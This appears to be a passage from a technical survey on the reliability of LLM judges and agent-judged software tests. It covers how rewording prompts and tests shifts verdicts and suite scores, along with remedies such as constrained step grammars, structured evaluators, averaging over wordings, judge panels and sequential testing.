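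In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5 397B judged 299 conversations with an old and a new prompt and gave the same verdict in 275 cases (92.0%). The new prompt asked for a different output format and for reasons before the verdict. The remaining 8% is not all due to the prompt, because some verdicts would probably have changed on a rerun with the same prompt. Switching to another judge made a bigger difference, with only 77% to 90% of verdicts matching Qwen3.5's.

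The length of the instructions may also affect how much verdicts change. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that the results of judging methods that rely directly on the text of the scoring criteria shift more than those of other methods when someone reorders or paraphrases the criteria. The gap between methods was smaller for short, simple criteria, which leave less room for interpretation.

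### Whether the wordings really mean the same

All these results depend on the assumption that the two prompts mean the same thing. If they don't, a judge that changes its verdict may be following instructions. Two prompts that look interchangeable can require different verdicts when evidence is missing. For example, one might be "mark the step as failed if the screenshots show that it did not work", and another "mark the step as passed only if the screenshots show that it worked". If the screenshots show neither, a careful judge passes the step under the first prompt and fails it under the second.

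Weng and colleagues checked equivalence most strictly. Three people compared each pair of policies on six points, including the scope of the rules, the exceptions, the burden of proof and what to do by default. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found no difference on any point. The resulting effects are among the smallest, though limiting the judges to two answers also helps keep effects small.

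The check in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* was looser. Three people rated whether each pair of prompts required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, which is high but means some pairs may really have differed. Subasic and colleagues suggest that adding "clear and easy" to a question about whether a response is understandable may make the question stricter. If so, some of the verdict changes they count are reasonable. But differences in meaning can explain only some of the changes, because people who worked from the same reworded prompts still agreed well.

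In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the second prompt also adds step-by-step instructions, which change how the judge works. The five changed majority verdicts therefore can't be attributed to rewording alone.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both wordings allow the same answers, concern the same quality and do not reverse the meaning of yes and no. They acknowledge that nobody rated whether the two prompts in each of the forty pairs mean the same thing, and they print all twenty wordings, which are short enough for readers to compare. "Factually correct" and "accurate" are near synonyms, so that pair seems unlikely to differ much in meaning.

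Checking for reversed answers was justified because one prompt in the withdrawn version asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant that it was accurate. A judge that answered both prompts correctly was therefore counted as contradicting itself. Every judge showed nearly the same rate of disagreement, which suggested that the problem was in the prompts rather than the models.

### The objection that rigid scoring is to blame

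In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. They gave seven models the same questions in twelve wordings and scored the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, rather than the answer it would write. In the other method, a language model compares the written answer with the correct one.

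On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across wordings with the rigid method and 0.005 with a judge. The judge also made the rankings of four open models much more stable, with an average correlation between wordings of 0.92, compared with 0.30 for the rigid method. Rules that recognise equivalent expressions can also work well. On mathematics problems, a program that uses them gave rankings about as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both).

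The objection is convincing for the studies it targets, but it does not explain all the sensitivity to wording. When people checked the answers by hand, they found that on 27% of questions a model was right under some of the twelve wordings and wrong under others.

Hua and colleagues reworded the questions given to the models being tested, but not the judge prompt. This is the main point of Bellibatlu and colleagues' reply, which argues that when a judge replaces rigid scoring, its own sensitivity to wording affects the results and needs to be measured. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* also had an easy task, because it could compare each answer with a known correct one. That is similar to judging a test step with an exact expected result, but not a step that asks whether a page "looks right".

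Bellibatlu and colleagues' second reply is that their answer sets are small and fixed and their program reads the answers strictly. This reply is weaker than the first because strict reading is itself a form of rigid scoring: the program counts an answer it cannot read as a disagreement. On the relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers 33% of the time under one set of prompts and 12% under the other, so much of its apparent sensitivity came from formatting. Bellibatlu and colleagues exclude that result from their averages. Unreadable answers cannot explain the largest effect, which was on coherence, because they were below 1% for every judge on that task.

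Gemini 3 Flash had a similar problem in the experiment by Weng and colleagues. Its rewording effect is 7.6% if only readable verdicts count, but 26.6% if every unreadable answer to a rewritten prompt counts as a changed verdict. The lower figure is probably fairer for research on how a model judges, but the higher one can be more realistic for a suite score, because under a rule like the one in the March version of Vibe Code Bench, an unreadable answer would fail the test even if the judge found that the software worked.

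## How rewording the tests moves the suite score

Rewording a test can change both what the agent does and how it decides the verdict, because the agent follows the test's steps as well as checking them. It may take a different path, end on a different page and base its verdict on different evidence. A new judge prompt changes how the judge decides, but it can leave the recorded session unchanged.

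In the ARTEMIS test, someone might change "Click on ALL NEWS" to "Open the news page". If the site has a second page of headlines, the agent may open that one instead. The assertion about ARTEMIS may then fail, although its wording has not changed.

An agent's reliability can also depend on the kind of action a test requires. When Bardet and colleagues measured clicking and filling in fields separately, Mistral Nemo 12B filled in fields correctly every time but was less reliable at clicking. This model would probably fail more often if a test were reworded to reach a page through a menu instead of the search box.

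The wording of an assertion can even determine whether code or a model checks it. Salva and Taguelmimt's program can translate sentences in 12 forms into coded rules. "Assert that 'ARTEMIS' is present" fits one of these forms, so code alone can confirm it. "Check that the page mentions ARTEMIS" means the same thing, but if it fits none of the 12 forms, the verdict depends on a model.

### Same meaning, settled ambiguity or new requirement

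Changing "Click on Register" to "Press the Register button" keeps the meaning of a test. If a rewording like this changes the verdicts by more than they vary between reruns of the same test, at least one wording is producing wrong verdicts. Other rewordings change what is being tested. "Register with an email address that is already in use" is a different test from "Register", so a different verdict doesn't indicate unreliability.

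Between these are rewordings that settle an ambiguity. The assertion by Salva and Taguelmimt that a term "is present 4 times" is an example. Its author can rewrite it to require exactly four or at least four:

| Times the term appears | "exactly 4 times" | "at least 4 times" | "4 times" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fail | fail | fail |
| 4 | pass | pass | pass |
| 5 | fail | pass | depends on the reading |

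The choice between "exactly 4 times" and "at least 4 times" only matters when the term appears more than four times. A team that compared the two wordings on a page with four courses would see no difference in verdicts until someone added a fifth. If the agent read "4 times" as "exactly 4 times" in 70% of runs, the page with five courses would pass 30% of the time. Rewriting the assertion would change the pass rate to 0% with "exactly" or 100% with "at least", and the verdict would no longer vary between reruns.

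Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WebTestPilot*, give an example that may have a similar cause. They showed five models the same screenshot ten times each and asked, "Does the shopping cart contain only one item?" The models gave seven different answers. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models, but the wording of the question may also contribute, because a cart with three units of one product could be counted as containing one item or three.

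Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much ambiguous task descriptions lower agents' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks checked by scripts. They rewrote the descriptions to state what the scripts required and ran each agent three times on both versions.

| Agent | Success rate, original | Success rate, clarified | Solved in all three runs, original | Solved in all three runs, clarified |
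|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

All three agents improved, but by different amounts. Claude's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 12.6 points to 5.0, so the ambiguous wording had affected the comparison between models as well as their scores.

Clarifying an agent-judged test wouldn't necessarily raise its score. The OSWorld scripts stayed the same, so clearer instructions could only bring the agents closer to a fixed standard, whereas rewording an agent-judged test can change the standard itself. For example, software that shows five courses would lose a point if the test required "exactly" some smaller number, but not if it required "at least" that number.

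### Detailed and concise instructions

The largest comparison of two wordings is in *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It uses GraceBench, a benchmark of 169 tasks in ten Android apps, run on physical phones. Each task has a concise instruction, which states the goal and any constraints, and a detailed one, which describes a path to the goal step by step. Eleven models tried each task once with each instruction, giving 1,859 pairs of runs.

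| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Succeeded with both instructions | 426 |
| Succeeded only with the concise one | 229 |
| Succeeded only with the detailed one | 213 |
| Failed with both | 991 |

The outcome differed in 442 pairs (24%). But the differences nearly cancelled out, so the overall success rate was 0.86 points higher with concise instructions (95% interval −1.9 to +3.7).

Some of those 442 outcomes would have changed without any rewording, but Zhang and colleagues did not repeat runs with the same instruction, so the number is unknown. As a rough comparison, 12% to 20% of the desktop tasks in *GUI-HARVEST* had mixed results over three runs, so any two runs disagreed on about 8% to 14%. The 24% in GraceBench is higher, so the rewording probably accounts for some of it. Results on phone apps with live content may also vary more between runs than results on a desktop that is reset each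 time.

Individual models' scores moved much more than the average score. Switching from detailed to concise instructions lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 10.1 points and raised GUI-Owl 1.5's by 7.1. The typical shift was 5.2 points, compared with the roughly 3.8 expected if all 442 changes had gone in random directions. This is moderate evidence that some models really do better with one style of instruction. The shifts also affect comparisons between models. DeepSeek was almost level with GPT-5.5 on detailed instructions (51.5% vs. 52.1%) but about eight points behind on concise ones (41.4% vs. 49.7%).

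The instructions also changed the path agents took, even when the success rate stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 63.9% of tasks with either set of instructions, but it completed an average of 62.6% of the required path with the concise set, compared with 73.9% with the other. Across all models, concise instructions raised the share of steps that left the expected path by 5.2 percentage points.

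Replacing a test's steps with its goal changes what the test requires, even though the goal stays the same. If "Find news about ARTEMIS" replaced the steps of the ARTEMIS test, an agent could use the site's search and never touch a broken "ALL NEWS" link. That detour may not matter to someone who only wants the task done, but the broken link could go unnoticed.

In other comparisons, the effect of detail depends on the model and on what the shorter instruction leaves out. In *GUI Testing Arena* (2024), LLaVA and Qwen2-VL did better with explicit test steps than with the purpose of the test, while GPT-4o's results hardly changed. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) reports a much larger difference for six mobile agents, which completed 59.3% of tasks with explicit instructions and 40.7% with implicit ones.

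The trial by Slack can't add evidence from actual tests, because its published failure rates combine the prose and structured instructions.

### Reworded requests and tool descriptions

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing only the wording. They took 199 requests that an agent should answer by calling the right software tool with the right values, such as looking up a gene mutation by its ID. They used GPT-5 mini to reword the requests in one version and the tool descriptions in another, and GPT-4o mini to add typing errors to the requests in a third. They scored the answers of 21 models with coded rules.

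| Change | Average change in accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded tool descriptions | −0.3 points | −4.5 to +1.5 |
| Reworded requests | −2.1 points | −8.5 to +1.0 |
| Typing errors in requests | −7.7 points | −13.1 to −3.0 |

Rewording the requests lowered accuracy for 18 of the 21 models. This is weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would be, because every model received the same 199 rewrites, and a few bad ones could have lowered most of the scores.

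The 95% interval for each model's change is about ±9 points, so no single change clearly differs from zero on its own. But the intervals are about as wide as they would be if the original and reworded requests were unrelated tasks, so counting the tasks each model gained and lost would be more sensitive. OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest drop, a net loss of 17 tasks. If gains and losses were equally likely, a difference that large would be unusual unless at least 75 of the 199 results had changed.

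To check that the rewrites kept their meaning, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate about 50 pairs of each type on a scale from 1 to 5. Reworded requests averaged 5.00 and tool descriptions 4.98. No pair scored below 3.

This check would be too loose for tests. For example, one pair with a perfect score changes "What day is it today?" to "What is the date today?" The benchmark scores the tool call, which is the same for both questions, but their answers differ. A test that asserts the correct day can fail on a page that shows only the correct date. For an agent-judged test, two wordings are equivalent only if they require the same actions and accept the same results.

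GraceBench and AgentRobustBench both measure whether agents complete tasks. The agents don't judge software, so the results are evidence of how wording affects what an agent does in the first part of an agent-judged test, but not of how it affects the verdict.

The effect on tests may differ in size from the effect on AgentRobustBench. Each request in AgentRobustBench needs one correct answer, while a test often has about ten steps. If a rewording caused an extra 2% of steps to fail, independently of each other, about 18% of working ten-step tests would fail when every step must pass. But clicking a named button is probably easier than filling in a tool call correctly, so far fewer steps could fail because of rewording.

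### From flipped verdicts to the suite score

The change in the suite score depends on how many verdicts flip and in which direction. In a suite of 100 tests, each flip moves the score by one point. If 6 verdicts flip in random directions, most of the movement cancels out, and the net change has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 points. If all 6 flip from pass to fail, the score drops by 6 points.

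| Suite | Flipped verdicts | Random directions | Three quarters in one direction | All in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tests | 6 | typically 2.4 points | 3 points on average | 6 points |
| 1,000 tests | 60 | typically 0.8 points | 3 points on average | 6 points |

A larger suite therefore makes the score more stable only when the verdicts flip in random directions. If 60 of 1,000 verdicts flip this way, the net change has a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7 tests, which is less than one percentage point.

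It is reasonable to assume that verdicts change in random directions if the two wordings are equally clear. If the new wording confuses the agent, the direction depends on how good the software is. On software that passes 95 of 100 tests, a wording that reverses 6% of verdicts would turn 5.7 passes into fails and only 0.3 fails into passes on average, so the score would drop by 5.4 points. On software that passes half the tests, the average score would not change. Confusing wording therefore lowers the scores of the best software the most and narrows the gap between systems.

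When someone rewords each test separately, the effects can differ from test to test and partly cancel. Changing an instruction that all the tests share is more likely to push the score in one direction, because it affects every test in the same way. If rewording the sign-up step in the Zeeter tests led the agent to the sign-in form instead, most of the suite could fail. Adding a rule such as "wait until the page has finished loading" could raise the score by preventing false fails throughout the suite.

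Separate rewrites can also move the suite score in the same direction if one person or model writes them all. Someone who changes "is visible" to "is clearly visible" in every test makes the whole suite stricter. Routinely combining short steps can change the score too, because a test with fewer steps may be allowed fewer failures.

If the shared part of the effect has a standard deviation of 2 points and the separate flips add the random movement in the table, the total standard deviation for 100 tests is √(2² + 2.4²), or about 3.2 points. For 1,000 tests, it is still about 2.1 points.

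### Measuring the effect directly

Teoh and colleagues come closest to studying reworded tests directly. Their agent, WebTestPilot, tests web applications against requirements written in ordinary language. The benchmark has 100 requirements for four open-source applications, including an online shop and an invoicing system. The researchers used a single version of each application and planted one bug for each requirement, modelled on kinds of bugs that users had reported. WebTestPilot found 96% of the bugs, and 96% of its bug reports were correct.

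Teoh and colleagues also tried requirements with typos, grammatical mistakes, redundant sentences, abbreviations or a different style. They report that the agent handles all of these.

This may be partly because WebTestPilot turns each requirement into a standard form before testing. It splits the text into steps, each with a starting condition, an action and an expected result. A language model then writes the conditions and expected results as code. For "the product is now in the cart", the code compares the cart before and after the click and checks the product, quantity, price and subtotal. If two wordings produce the same code, they set the same requirement.

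But the model that writes the code can also add requirements. The sentence about the cart, for example, doesn't mention a subtotal. If a longer or shorter wording led the model to infer different checks, the test would become stricter or more lenient without its author noticing.

Whether an agent copes with untidy requirements is a different question from how far a suite score moves when someone rewrites clear ones. Measuring that would take an experiment with the following parts:

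- The software, the agent and the judge prompt stay fixed, and every run starts from the same state. Some of the applications contain known defects, so that the correct verdicts are known.
- People check that each new wording requires the same actions and accepts the same results as the original. Rewrites that settle an ambiguity form a separate group.
- The agent runs both wordings several times in mixed order, so that the researchers can subtract rerun noise.
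- The judge also assesses the recorded sessions from each wording using the assertions from the other. This shows whether a verdict changed because the agent took a different path or because the judge applied a different standard.
- One part of the experiment changes only the instructions that all tests share, and another changes only individual tests.

The results should include both scores and the number of verdicts that flipped in each direction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler measure, which is accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. With GraceBench's detailed instructions as the originals, the ratio would be 655/639, which is capped to a perfect 1 even though 442 outcomes changed. The cap also hides any increase in the score caused by rewording.

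If two runs with the same wording disagree on 10% of tests, such an experiment would need about 2,000 runs to measure the change in score to within about 2 points (100 independent tests, each run ten times with each of the two wordings). Those runs would cost about $3,000 at the $1.48 per test that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost as a judge in Vibe Code Bench, or $30,000 to $60,000 at the $15 to $30 per run that Slack paid. The result would apply to only one set of rewrites, so finding out how much rewording usually changes the score would require several sets by different writers.

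## What makes verdicts and scores steadier

More precise tests or a redesigned judge can make verdicts steadier, though not necessarily correct. Averaging over runs, wordings or judges can make scores steadier.

### Steps with only one reading

The extended version of Salva's procedure, published in the *Software Quality Journal* in 2026, checks each navigation step against a grammar, a set of rules for which sentences a step may use, before the agent acts. For example, "Click on 'Register'" fits the grammar, but a step that fills in four form fields at once doesn't, so a language model rewrites it as four steps. If the first new step still doesn't fit, the run ends as inconclusive.

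The rewriting can change the test. In one of Salva's examples, a step telling the agent to click twice on "My Account" becomes "Click on 'My Account'". This is harmless on most websites, but it would ruin a test of double-clicking. Salva does not rewrite assertions, because that could change what the test is meant to check. The grammar therefore does not clarify ambiguous assertions such as "the term 'Course' is present 4 times".

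With Llama 3.3 70B, Salva reports false fails in less than 1% of runs and false passes in less than 4%. The second figure comes from 45 tests that include incorrect behaviour. In the correction formula, s − f is about 0.95, which is excellent. But Salva wrote the tests to meet the procedure's conditions, so a team's existing tests would probably give less reliable verdicts.

The results also depend heavily on the model. The table covers working applications only, so every run should have passed.

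| Model | Runs ending in fail | Runs ending in fail or inconclusive | Tests with at least one fail | Tests with at least one fail or inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.3% | 10% | 9.4% | 39% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 24% | 34% | 26% | 42% |

Salva also ran the same tests with a simpler program that had none of these checks. It produced more false fails with every model, but slightly fewer of its tests had a run that didn't pass. The checks therefore mostly turn false fails into inconclusive runs and do not make more tests pass on every run. A suite that counts inconclusive runs as fails would gain little from the checks.

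Running the larger model requires a server with a powerful graphics card. To reduce that cost, Bardet and colleagues suggest giving each kind of step to the smallest model that handles it well. For example, Mistral Nemo could fill in forms while a stronger model reads the assertions. They measured the models' abilities separately and have not yet tried combining them on whole tests.

### A judge with less to decide

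*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the judge. Its 77 everyday tasks include comparing products and planning a trip, and the judge (GPT-5.4) grades the files that an agent delivers. First, a program checks whatever it can calculate, such as whether costs add up and stay under a limit, and a separate check compares the agent's claims with the web pages it cites. The judge then receives these findings and scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5.

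The researchers compared this full evaluator with two simpler judges. One used only the written descriptions, and the other used a single general prompt for all tasks. Each judged the same 50 records five times.

| Judge | Average score | Standard deviation between reruns | Runs to average for the same steadiness as the full evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluator | 50.1% | 1.41 points | 1 |
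| Descriptions only | 66.7% | 2.64 points | about 4 |
| One general prompt | 61.0% | 4.51 points | about 10 |

The last column squares the ratio of the standard deviations, because averaging n independent runs divides the standard deviation by √n. By this measure, one run of a better judge varies as little as the average of ten runs of a poor one. Part of the gain may be mechanical, though, because work in the wrong format automatically scores zero on every part, so its score can't vary.

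The full evaluator also gave much lower scores, but two other checks support it. It caught 90.7% of the faults the researchers planted in the records, while the simpler judges missed more faults of several kinds. GPT-5.4's scores for the parts of a task also agreed with human scores about as closely as two people's scores agreed with each other (kappa of 0.63 and 0.64).

The main drawback is the human work required. At least three people wrote the criteria for every task, 7.6 on average, and revised them after pilot runs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a less laborious version, in which a model writes the criteria for a question once and reuses them for every pair of answers. This made the judge's standards shift less from one comparison to the next. But if the model leaves out an important criterion, every verdict on that question is affected.

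Testers of web applications could divide the work in the same way. In the Zeeter feed test, a program could compare the order of the posts before and after sorting, and the judge would only need to answer questions that code can't.

### More wordings instead of more repeats

Repeating a test averages out rerun noise, but every repeat keeps the effect of the wording. Suppose that the choice of wording gives a suite score a standard deviation of 3 points, and that reruns add another 2. If a team uses m wordings and runs each one k times, the average score has a standard deviation of:

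√(3² / m + 2² / (m × k))

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 points |

With a single wording, even a thousand runs would leave 3 points of noise from the wording. Ten runs add the same rerun noise however the team divides them among wordings, so using more wordings reduces the total noise without more runs. However, someone has to write the extra wordings and check that they are equivalent.

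The runs are also expensive. At $1.48 per test, the cost with Claude Sonnet 4.6, running Vibe Code Bench's 473 tests ten times would cost about $7,000 for each model on the leaderboard. Rewording only the judge prompt should be cheaper if the judge can reuse recorded sessions.

The formula assumes that the effects of the wordings are independent, which may not be true if one person or model writes them all. If wording shifts two systems' scores equally, it matters less for comparing them than for judging either against a fixed pass mark.

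Subasic and colleagues measured how much rewording the judge prompt changes verdicts. They also tested how much averaging helps by comparing scores from five wordings with human ratings on three datasets. The table shows the correlations.

| Dataset | Default wording | Average of five wordings | Only items where most wordings agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
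| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Averaging helped on all three datasets. The correlations in the last column are even higher, but they leave out the items on which no score had a majority, and those are probably the hardest. When the researchers used the average score for those items instead, the correlation fell below that of plain averaging on two of the three datasets. Dropping disputed tests from a suite would likewise make the judge look more reliable than it is.

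Using five wordings takes five calls to the judge per item, so Subasic and colleagues use the extra wordings selectively. They trained a small language model, DeBERTa, to predict whether the first verdict on an item will match the majority verdict across all five wordings. If it predicts a match, the first verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge tries more wordings. They estimate that this takes about two calls per item instead of five and recovers 86% of the decisions.

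That cost estimate is probably too low. It assumes that 69% of all items stop after one call, but 69% is the share of *stable* items that DeBERTa recognises. On tasks with more than two possible answers, only 44% of first verdicts match the majority. DeBERTa would stop after one call on 69% of those and, by mistake, on 15% of the others, which makes about 39% of all items. The remaining items need at least 4.25 calls on average:

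0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 4.25 = 2.98

The method therefore needs about three calls and saves 40%, not 60%. Subasic and colleagues also did not compare the method with repeating one prompt the same number of times, so some of the gain may come from collecting more verdicts rather than from varying the wording.

The advice for yes-or-no verdicts is not to use several wordings, because the first verdict nearly always matches the majority. This is reasonable for a single test, but less so for a suite score if the few verdicts that differ from the majority all differ in the same direction.

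### Panels of judges

A vote among different models protects a score against one unusual judge. In Vibe Code Bench, for instance, the other three judges could usually have outvoted GPT-5.2. It is less clear whether a vote is also steadier than a good single judge.

In *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms* (Ghali, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), three Claude models reviewed test cases that an AI system had proposed for two hardware platforms. Each model accepted or rejected each case, and the majority decided. The researchers repeated the whole review three times. The numbers after ± are standard deviations between the repeats.

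| Reviewer | Accepted, platform A | Accepted, platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.7% ± 10.2 | 77.2% ± 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7% ± 4.1 | 94.7% ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.7% ± 7.4 | 71.9% ± 6.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.6% ± 6.1 | 75.4% ± 6.1 |
| Human engineer | 78.3% | 68.4% |

Ghali and colleagues conclude that voting stabilises the result. On platform A, the vote varied less than either Opus model but more than Sonnet 4.6. On platform B, it was no steadier than any of the three models. These figures are rough because platform A had only 23 cases and platform B only 19, so one changed verdict moves the rate by four or five points.

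The vote limited the influence of Sonnet 4.6 on platform B, where that model accepted far more cases than the engineer did. But combining a steady judge with noisier ones can give a less steady result than using the steady judge alone. Even if the three models' variations on platform A were independent, the average of their acceptance rates would have a standard deviation of √(10.2² + 4.1² + 7.4²) / 3, or 4.4 points, slightly more than the 4.1 points for Sonnet 4.6 alone.

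Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a vote can improve accuracy. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families as judges. In the main experiment, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority answer from 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6.

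The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the prompt for all nine left the panel worth almost the same number of independent votes, 2.17, so using several wordings can reduce the effect of wording without making the judges' errors more independent. Some of the errors may reflect items on which people also disagree, but even when at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

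Kohli stresses that the best single judge matched the panel on this dataset, at 71.8%, and beat it on the other three. This comparison understates the panel's value, because finding the best judge requires human labels. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so picking one at random would on average score 4.5 points below the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shopping, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations counted for only about 2.6 independent votes but still beat every member. Adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

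Asking the same judge several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on a set of deliberately difficult comparisons. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. For MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five votes equivalent to only about 1.3 to 1.4 independent votes.

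Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. Weak judges improved by up to 32 percentage points when paired with strong ones. But Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy after debating, while GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%. The weaker judge may have adopted the stronger one's answers, in which case a team could save money by using only the stronger judge.

Even a panel of stronger models can share the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a specialised judging model had been confidently wrong. The median verdict of three larger language models matched the wrong answer in 82 of them, although some of the human labels may also have been wrong. When accepting an answer is high-risk, *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore uses a separate check against evidence instead of relying on the panel's agreement. For a checkout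 test, a database query could confirm that the order exists.

### Verdicts that can stay undecided

For tests that pass on some runs and fail on others, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) sets a minimum pass rate and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate from repeated runs. The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive", meaning there were too few runs to decide. Salva uses the same word for a single run that went wrong.

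With a minimum of 85%, a test that passes 90% of its runs needs about 200 runs to pass:

| Runs | Passes | Lower end of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | just over 85% | pass |

At $1.48 per run, the 200 runs would cost almost $300 for a single test. Bhardwaj reduces this cost with a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For example, if a pass rate of 90% is acceptable and 80% is not, the program tracks how likely the results are at 80% divided by how likely they are at 90%. This ratio starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.8 / 0.9, and each fail multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.1. If the accepted risk is 5% for a false alarm and 10% for a missed problem, the test fails once the ratio reaches 18 and passes once it falls to about 0.105. Five fails in a row from the start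 would end the test, as would 20 passes.

According to Bhardwaj, a fixed-length test needs 109 runs for this example. The sequential test needs about 54 on average if the true rate is 80% or 90%. (The published example gives 34 runs for a true rate of 80%, but the paper's formula gives 54.) In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping early saved 78% of the runs. Those runs cost about three cents each, so browser tests would still cost much more even with the same saving.

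A suite passes only if every test passes, and it fails if any test fails, so the risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If each test has a 5% risk, a suite of 20 independent tests on acceptable software has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Bhardwaj corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from individual tests, which usually means more runs.

AgentAssay was designed for testing agents, whose own behaviour varies. When an agent tests ordinary software, much of the variation comes from the tester, so the minimum pass rate must lie between the f and s of the correction formula. With a minimum of 85%, a judge with s = 0.80 would fail everything given enough runs.

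### Comparing two scores

Repeated runs and confidence intervals are of little use for comparing two scores if something else changed between them, most obviously the judge. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes of Qwen3 or neighbouring releases of MiniMax, and found a reliable improvement in only two, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size. An upgraded judge can therefore change scores without being clearly more accurate.

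Small rules in the grading program can also affect scores. In the debates run by Yang and colleagues, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. It did not record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.

| What to keep the same | What to report with the score |
|---|---|
| Judge model, version and judge prompt | False-pass and false-fail rates on hand-labelled tests |
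| Wording of the tests | Number of wordings, and the spread between them |
| Agent's tools, action limit and starting state | Number of runs, and the spread between them |
| Scoring rule | Number of inconclusive and unreadable verdicts, and how they count |
| Members of a panel and the voting rule | Correlation between the judges' errors |

When a benchmark has to change its judge, it can regrade the old software so that all scores come from the same procedure. Vals AI did this in November for Vibe Code Bench. Regrading works less well if the verdict depends on live data. In EverydayBench, the average score for the same stored work fell from 69.0% to 63.0% when it was regraded after 20 days, and to 61.4% after 30 days, because the web pages that the agents had cited had changed. New runs by three agents a month apart showed no such decline. A fair comparison on live data therefore requires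 running and grading both systems at about the same time.

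## Whether the scores measure what they are said to measure

A test suite can give almost the same score each time it is run and still be a poor guide to whether the software works. If Zeeter passes 84% of its tests, its developers may conclude that most of its features work for users and that they can release it. Each of these conclusions needs its own evidence.

### From verdicts to a decision

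Michael Kane, a researcher in educational measurement, developed a way to examine such conclusions for exams. On his account, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. The same suite can therefore be valid for ranking two programs and invalid for deciding whether to release one of them. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) lists Kane's four inferences as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and implication. For agent-judged tests, they could look like this:

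| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The verdicts are right | Human verdicts on the same tests, with separate rates for false passes and false fails |
| Generalization | Other runs and equivalent wordings would give about the same score | Reruns and rewordings |
| Extrapolation | The suite stands for how the software behaves in real use | Comparison with the defects that users find |
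| Implication | The score supports the decision | An estimate of how often the decision would be wrong, and at what cost |

The rewording effect breaks the generalization inference. If a suite scores 80% in one wording and 74% in another with the same meaning, the scores depend on the wording as well as the software. The effect also weakens the scoring inference, because two different verdicts on the same behaviour can't both be right.

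Rejudging stored records can understate how much a software-testing agent's verdicts vary, because the agent gathers new evidence on every run. In *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), AI judges rated the engineering quality of 30 published AI agents from their code and documentation. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 agents got the same level. When the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did.

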